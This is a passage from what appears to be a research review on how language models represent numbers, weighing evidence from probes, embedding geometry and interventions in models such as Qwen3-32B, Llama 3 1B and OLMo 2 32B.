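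A model can receive every digit in a convenient form and still fail to repeat a procedure as many times as a problem requires, so this comparison doesn't identify something that ordinary embeddings lack. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding digit by digit, its accuracy fell from 90% with 5 digits to 39% with 35. Even with 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps.

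### Which standards the embeddings meet

The evidence differs for the number embeddings and the later representations:

| Standard | Number embeddings | Later number representations |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Met in most models tested | Met, including in ordinary text |
| Geometry | Partly met | Partly met |
| Generalisation | Met within the range 0 to 999 | Met for held-out numbers and new layers |
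| Use | Weak evidence | Good evidence for addition, less for other tasks |

The sinusoidal probe is the best evidence that numbers can be decoded from their embeddings and that the decoding generalises, because it identifies held-out numbers exactly and fails when the embeddings are shuffled. This result doesn't apply above 999, where these models no longer have a single embedding for each number. The embeddings only partly meet the geometry standard, because they reflect decimal patterns as well as size, which can put 27 closer to 37 than to 28.

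The results from adjusting embeddings in Llama 3 1B suggest that the wave pattern plays a causal role, but OLMo 2 32B is accurate without a clear wave pattern. Number embeddings contain detailed numerical information in most of the models tested, but the evidence that models calculate with a structured representation of numbers comes mainly from what their layers compute from those embeddings.
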